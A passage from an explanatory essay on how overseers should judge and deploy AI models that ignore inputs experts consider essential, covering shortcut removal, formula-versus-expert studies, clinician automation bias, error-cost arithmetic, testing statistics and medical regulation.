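| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If the classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender 50% of the time. Removing the features brought the match close to 50% without any training examples of male nurses or female professors. The further training used the original biographies, in which gender still revealed the answer, but the classifier did not go back to relying on it.

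This is strong evidence that human judgement can repair a classifier, but the conditions were favourable. The people who judged the features had built the test and knew that gender was the misleading cue. The model was very small by current standards, and the features failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in its activations, so a shortcut could remain in the part they missed.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) build the restriction into training by adding a penalty that grows with an unwanted concept's influence on the output. The network may still represent the concept but shouldn't base its answer on it. In one test, the background of each training photograph perfectly predicted the type of bird. Networks trained with the penalty reached ceiling accuracy even on the hardest group of photographs. The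 method also worked on chest X-rays with a planted shortcut, where the researchers partly automated the search for the concept to penalise.

Fel and colleagues also found that a concept can seem to have been removed when it is still there. Sometimes a simple probe no longer detected the concept, but a more complex one did. An overseer who hears that a developer has removed a shortcut should therefore ask for a test in which relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

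### When the irrelevant feature is a discovery

Everyone in the biography experiment could agree that gender doesn't make someone a nurse. Deciding what to remove is harder when a model may be using a real pattern that its judges don't know about, because a judge who removes whatever looks irrelevant will remove discoveries as well as shortcuts.

A glaucoma specialist might delete every feature outside the optic disc, including subtle changes in the nerve fibres. A radiologist who trusted the standard grade might remove the signs that helped the knee network predict pain. The grandmaster who called AlphaZero's plan "not natural" might have deleted the idea behind it. Experts can also make the opposite mistake and keep a familiar feature that the model uses wrongly, such as pigmentation in ModelDerm.

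These judgements can be uncertain, as with hair and brown spots in the skin photographs. DeGrave and colleagues point out that brown spots may reflect sun exposure, which increases the risk of melanoma. A dermatologist can't tell from the picture alone whether the spots are a legitimate proxy or a shortcut, and the answer could differ between clinics.

Developers can test whether to keep a strange feature by comparing the model with and without it on new data. Suppose that removing the feature lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.85 at the original hospital (these figures are invented). If the full model then scores 0.78 at several new hospitals and the trimmed one 0.84, the feature was probably a shortcut. If the full model scores 0.89 and the trimmed one 0.84, the feature still improves the predictions.

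That second result still wouldn't prove a discovery, because the feature could be a confounder that is the same everywhere, like the positioning in Oh and Jin's example. Researchers would need to change the feature while holding the suspected confounder fixed, or compare patients who are alike in that respect. An explanation makes this easier by identifying the feature to test.

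## How the cases differ and when to defer

An overseer who has tested a model, and perhaps seen an explanation of it, still has to decide what to let it do. The cases so far call for different decisions because the models ignored inputs for different reasons, and because some errors would show up within hours and others only after years.

| System | What it seemed to ignore | Decisive test | Verdict | When an error would show |
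|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-ray detectors | Most signs in the lungs | Swapping text markers between images | Mostly a shortcut | Days, once laboratory results arrive |
| Glaucoma network | The optic disc | Retraining with the disc covered | Probably real signs, though age may contribute | Months or years |
| Vision-language models | The image | Changing the image but not the question | Scores partly reflect clues in the text | When a radiologist reads the same scan |
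| Knee-pain network | The standard grade | Retraining without Black patients | Probably a partial discovery | Months or years after treatment |
| Tumour-slide networks | Signs specific to one mutation | Comparing patients with the same accompanying marker | A proxy that fails when the markers diverge | When a laboratory runs the direct test |
| Learned weather models | Equations of motion, fine detail | Forecasting new storms | A discovery, within the range of past storms | Hours to 15 days |
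| Co-folding programs | Chemistry of the binding pocket | Altering the pocket | Useful mainly for familiar proteins | Weeks to months |
| Alloy network | X-ray peaks | Robustness tests | Probably a shortcut | Hours, if someone repeats the analysis |
| AlphaZero | Material | Reading its activations | Counted material, but other things outweighed it | The end of the game |
| KataGo | Liberties of a surrounded ring | Training an opponent to beat it | A rare flaw that opponents can exploit | The first game against such an opponent |
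| CoinRun agent | The coin | Moving the coin | The wrong goal | As soon as the coin moves |
| Pong agents | The ball | Holding the other paddle still | A shortcut | The first match against a person |
| Robot-arm models | The instruction | Asking for a new task in the same scene | A shortcut where the scene reveals the task | At once, if someone is watching |
| Pneumonia models | The danger of asthma | Reading a simpler model's rules | Accurate predictions, harmful if followed | After patients had died |

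Specialists were clearly wrong only about the weather models, and probably wrong in part about the knee network. But the table is a poor guide to how often experts are right, since researchers tend to study cases like these because something looks odd, so it doesn't justify siding with experts by default. Comparisons that start from ordinary decisions favour the formula much more.

### Seventy years of formulas against experts

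In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' judgements with simple formulas based on past cases. In one of his earliest examples, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and expected those with at least ten to do well on parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that the formula was right about 86% of the men it classed as unlikely to break parole and 51% of those it classed as likely to. One prison psychiatrist scored 85% and 30%, and another 80% and 51%. The psychiatrists also set some men aside as uncertain, while the formula classified everyone.

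Later reviews found much the same. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in *Science* in 1989 that formulas equalled or beat experts in almost all of nearly 100 comparisons. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 predictions in 2000 and found formulas better by at least five percentage points in 46% of them and experts better by that much in fewer than 6%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) found a smaller advantage for formulas in mental health. By Recht's account, 52% of its 48 strictest comparisons favoured the formula and 10% the expert.

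Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers set up the contest. Suppose a method must give the same prediction $p(x)$ to everyone with the same recorded data $x$. Its average penalty is

$$\frac1N\sum_i S\big(p(x_i),y_i\big)=\sum_x\frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S\big(p(x),1\big)+(1-q_x)\,S\big(p(x),0\big)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, $n_x$ is the number of people with data $x$, and $q_x$ is the share of them who have the outcome. The best prediction for each group depends only on $q_x$. If the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is $q_x$. A formula estimates $q_x$ by counting thousands of cases, while an expert estimates it from memory. The expert can therefore predict better only by knowing something that isn't in $x$, or because the formula's cases are too few or out of date.

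The argument gives an overseer a good reason to trust a formula on cases like those it was tested on, but it assumes that future cases resemble past ones. A model that relies on a shortcut would also beat experts on those familiar cases. The COVID-19 detectors, for example, would probably have beaten radiologists on images from the collections used to train them.

Formulas also have less of an advantage in medical studies. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) examined 46 comparisons between rules and doctors' own diagnoses. Doctors and rules missed a similar share of cases in 36 of them, and no rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than doctors did. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found a median AUC of 0.73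 for models that predict how patients will fare and 0.71 for clinicians. The models' probabilities were more accurate in the four studies that compared them, though 39 of the review's 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

One likely reason for the difference is that doctors can examine the patient and may notice things that aren't in the data. In Meehl's comparison, both sides have the same information.

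### A chest-pain rule with four inputs

The cardiologist Lee Goldman and his colleagues developed a rule for emergency patients who might be having a heart attack. It uses the electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and three signs: low blood pressure, fluid in the lungs and unstable heart disease. The rule leaves out smoking, diabetes and family history, although doctors routinely ask about them.

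Those factors raise a person's long-term risk of heart disease. But the rule predicts only major complications within 72 hours, and the risk factors may add little to that prediction once a doctor has the electrocardiogram.

*Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002), by Brendan Reilly's team, tested the rule at a large US public hospital. The team compared 207 patients admitted before the hospital adopted the rule with 1,008 admitted afterwards. Among patients without major complications, the share whom doctors kept out of scarce cardiac beds rose from 21% to 36%. Among patients with major complications, the share in cardiac beds went from 89% to 94%.

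The second result is much less certain than the first. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 39, so we can't rule out that the rule made care somewhat less safe. Other changes at the hospital between 1997 and 1999 could have affected both figures. Still, doctors made better use of beds with a rule that ignored much of what they normally considered.

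In an earlier check of the rule, *Performance and potential impact of a chest pain prediction rule*, Reilly and Durairaj found a different gap. Of the patients the rule classed as "very low risk", 27% had other illnesses that required hospital treatment. The rule wasn't wrong about their hearts, but a doctor who sent them home because of it would have been using a prediction about heart risk to decide whether they needed hospital care for any reason.

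### When an expert says this case is different

In Meehl's famous example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this week, which the formula can't account for, should ignore the prediction.

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice broken legs, but he said we should still count how often they are right when they claim an exception, and ignore their exceptions if they do worse than the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override because everyone can see it and its effect is nearly certain, while few real exceptions are that clear.

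Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well bail judges decide when to overrule an algorithm. The judges in one large American city received the algorithm's estimate of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, but could overrule its recommendation. The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

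Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more on characteristics such as race.

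The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an overseer couldn't identify the good judges by counting overrides. The overseer would have to record each override and compare its outcome with the model's advice, as Meehl proposed.

Even then the outcomes can be ambiguous. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI system to look for blood clots in the lungs on over 100,000 scans. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the system had not flagged, radiologist and system agreed that 54% of later scans within 30 days showed no clot. Many of those overrides may have been mistakes, but clots can also clear with treatment. The radiologists rejected 30% of the system's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. That could mean the system had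 earned their trust or that they had become less vigilant.

### Doctors working with AI

Keeping a doctor in charge should let a hospital use good advice and discard bad advice. In trials, doctors often fail to do either.

Physicians leave good AI advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved physicians' scores, but physicians and AI together still didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

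In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American physicians questions of the kind that general doctors send to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those without AI, but many AI systems working alone scored higher still. According to the chat records, physicians often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both the model and the plans they actually wrote.

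Doctors also accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so real systems may mislead people less often.

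Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and consulting the model was optional. Those whose model gave deliberately flawed suggestions still scored significantly lower than those who received no flawed advice. Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx* puts the average scores at 73% and 85%.

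*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) had a more encouraging result. The researchers first tested a model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations appeared better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want help. The researchers then gave 228 physicians six complex cases and varied how the model presented its advice.

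| What physicians saw | Best treatment chosen | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation. When it was poor, they often chose a slightly different, better treatment. Several wrote that the advice had made them think harder. But none of the three formats was significantly better than no advice, so the study shows that physicians can resist a weak model's advice but doesn't show that the model helped them.

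The study is also a limited test of discovery, because a panel of five specialists decided in advance which treatments were best. If the model had found a good treatment that they had overlooked, it would have counted as an error.

### When some errors cost more than others

The warning sign that the hospital committee's model ignores resembles a broken leg. Among 10,000 patients, the model makes 495 errors with ordinary patients and 80 with patients who have the sign. Clinicians make 990 and 10. If an error with the sign costs as much as $k$ ordinary errors, the model is worse when

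$$495+80k>990+10k,\qquad\text{or } k>\frac{495}{70}\approx7.1 .$$

The model makes 425 fewer errors than the clinicians, but it is the worse choice if missing one of the rare emergencies is more than about seven times as bad as an ordinary mistake. The committee has to decide how much worse a missed emergency is, because that can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

Dividing the work avoids most of the conflict. Clinicians could decide for every patient with the sign and the model for everyone else.

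| Who decides | Ordinary errors | Errors with the sign | Total cost if $k=1$ | Total cost if $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 495 | 80 | 575 | 2,095 |
| Clinicians | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,190 |
| Clinicians for the sign, model for the rest | 495 | 10 | 505 | 695 |

The divided arrangement is better than either alone whenever $k$ is above zero, but it depends on staff spotting the sign. If they missed it in a quarter of the patients who had it, those 25 people would go to the model, adding about 18 errors. The arrangement also doesn't help patients with dangerous signs that nobody has thought to list.

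### How many cases without a failure are enough?

Before the committee lets the model handle patients with the sign, it might ask the developer to improve the model and prove that it no longer fails them. Suppose the new version makes no mistakes in $n$ such cases. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that perfect record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

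$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, if an AI handles 300 relevant cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The rule is too rough for only five cases, where the exact bound with no failures is 45%.

Only patients with the sign are relevant, and they make up 1% of all patients, so a random sample would need about 30,000 records to include 300 of them. The committee could instead search several years of records for the sign, or ask a specialist centre for cases. Either approach would take far less testing, but the cases have to resemble the ones the model will be used on.

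The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the population where people will use the model. Ten scans of one patient aren't ten independent cases, and a thousand ordinary Go games would reveal almost nothing about how a model would do against an opponent who sets out to create a vulnerable ring. There are no cases of storms stronger than any on record, so $n$ is zero for them.

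### Why some tests add little

A test can also help the committee judge whether the model relies on a discovery or a shortcut. How much it helps depends on how much more likely a discovery is to pass than a shortcut:

$$\frac{P(\text{discovery}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{discovery})}{P(\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{discovery})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{shortcut})}.$$

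As an example with invented figures, suppose a discovery and a shortcut start out as equally likely explanations. If 90% of discoveries and 30% of shortcuts would pass a test at a new hospital, a pass makes a discovery three times as likely as a shortcut.

The developer then offers results from three more hospitals. Each new pass should raise the odds by less than a factor of three. A shortcut that passed at the first hospital probably did so because staff there use similar machines or treat patients in similar ways, and the other hospitals may do the same. If 85% of the shortcuts that passed at the first hospital would also pass at each further one, each new pass multiplies the odds by only 1.06 (0.90/0.85).

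| Tests passed | Odds of a discovery | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One new hospital | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Four similar hospitals | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| Four hospitals, wrongly treated as independent | 81 to 1 | 99% |
| One new hospital and one counterfactual test | 27 to 1 | 96% |

In the last row, 90% of discoveries and 10% of shortcuts would pass the counterfactual test, whether or not they had passed at the hospital. This test distinguishes discoveries from shortcuts much better than testing at three extra hospitals does, because it can catch shortcuts that all the hospitals share.

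The starting odds also matter. If the images of ill and healthy people came from separate collections, then before any test a shortcut might be nine times as likely as a discovery. The same two passes would then leave the odds at only 3 to 1 in favor of a discovery.

Other AI systems used as reviewers can share blind spots in the same way. Wu and colleagues had models check medical advice and found that teams of models from different developers did better than teams in which one provider's models reviewed their own work. They suggest that models from different developers make partly different mistakes, so one can catch what another misses.

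### What an overseer can allow

The committee doesn't have to choose between trusting the model completely and rejecting it.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference | Tests cover the cases that matter and errors show quickly | Nobody is there to catch a failure that the tests missed |
| Use within tested conditions | Staff can tell when conditions have changed | Some people who would benefit don't get the model |
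| Experts decide when the ignored input is abnormal | People know which input matters and reliably record it | It misses dangers that nobody has listed |
| Silent running | Evidence is thin, but outcomes will soon arrive | Nobody benefits yet, and the effect on care stays unknown |
| Refusal | A failure could be severe and nobody could detect it in time | A real discovery goes unused |

The choice should depend heavily on how long errors take to show. Suppose a model would prevent 40 errors a month for three years, or 1,440 in all, if it relied on a discovery. If it relied on a shortcut, it would cause 400 extra errors a month until someone noticed. With a one-month delay, the shortcut would cause 400 errors, and using the model is worthwhile even if the odds of a discovery are only 1 to 3. With a twelve-month delay, it would cause 4,800 errors, and the odds would have to exceed 3.3 to 1.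 A hospital whose model had passed at one new hospital, with odds of 3 to 1, should use it if the delay is one month but not if it is twelve.

That calculation counts all errors as equal and assumes that people withdraw the model as soon as they notice a problem. It still shows why a surgeon should be slower to act on the knee network than forecasters are to use a learned hurricane model, even if the evidence for both were equally good.

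If the overseer chooses to send some cases to experts, it should write down the triggers in advance. "The warning sign is present" is a good trigger, because staff can apply it consistently and the committee can check how those cases turn out. "The doctor feels unsure" would probably lead to too many exceptions, a problem Meehl and his colleagues described. Doctors should still be able to override the model for a reason nobody foresaw, but the hospital should record the reason and the result. If overrides for a particular reason keep proving correct, the hospital can make that reason a trigger.

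Refusing the model also harms patients, even though it looks cautious. Clinicians would go on making about 1,000 errors per 10,000 patients, compared with 505 under the divided arrangement. In a similar comparison by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, while the AI systems' recommendations did so in 3% to 25%. Refusing an AI system seldom means doing nothing, since a doctor still treats the patient, but the difference may be small where the wait for a specialist is long.

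The harm from refusing a model is also easy to overlook, because nobody records the diagnoses it would have made. Running the model without acting on its output would reveal some of them. An overseer inclined to refuse a model only because it ignores a familiar input should usually try this first.

### Answers that need no trust in their source

In some fields, people can accept an AI system's answer without settling whether the system is reliable. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, in The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's system ran an Anthropic model that isn't public. Few mathematicians could examine that model.

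Overseers don't need to trust the AI that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, has certified the result, as Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). It doesn't matter whether the model found the proof by deep insight or a lucky guess, or whether it ignored every method that specialists recommend. People still have to trust Lean and make sure that the statement it checked is the conjecture they meant.

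Few of the other cases allow such a complete check, but some allow a partial one, which catches only the errors it was written to detect. For example, a short program can reject a predicted drug position in which atoms overlap, and a simple check stops the chess network from repeating a position when it is winning.

Bail decisions are close to the opposite extreme. If an algorithm recommends detention and the judge agrees, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. If the algorithm is also unreadable, the overseer can't check how it reached the recommendation or whether it was right. A long record adds little, because it doesn't show what detained defendants would have done. The overseer then needs other evidence, such as the comparison between strict and lenient judges, and should not allow the system to be used for decisions where no such evidence exists.

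### What medical regulators require

American law gives some weight to whether doctors can check software's recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors can fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices if it lets them independently review the basis for its advice and doesn't analyse medical images or signals. A neural network that reads X-rays therefore counts as a device even if it gives doctors a good explanation of its results.

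The developer of such a device usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, which generally doesn't require a randomised trial of patient outcomes. A 2022 law also lets the agency approve a plan for future changes in advance, so developers can update a model within agreed limits.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence before they sell a device and to keep collecting it afterwards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. These oversight requirements had not yet taken effect for medical devices in late 2026. The trial of AI-trained physicians also suggests that alertness alone may not protect patients.

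Neither set of rules requires a model to use the inputs specialists consider essential, or to be tested on a minimum number of cases in which those inputs are abnormal. A hospital that wants such evidence has to ask the developer for it or collect it itself.
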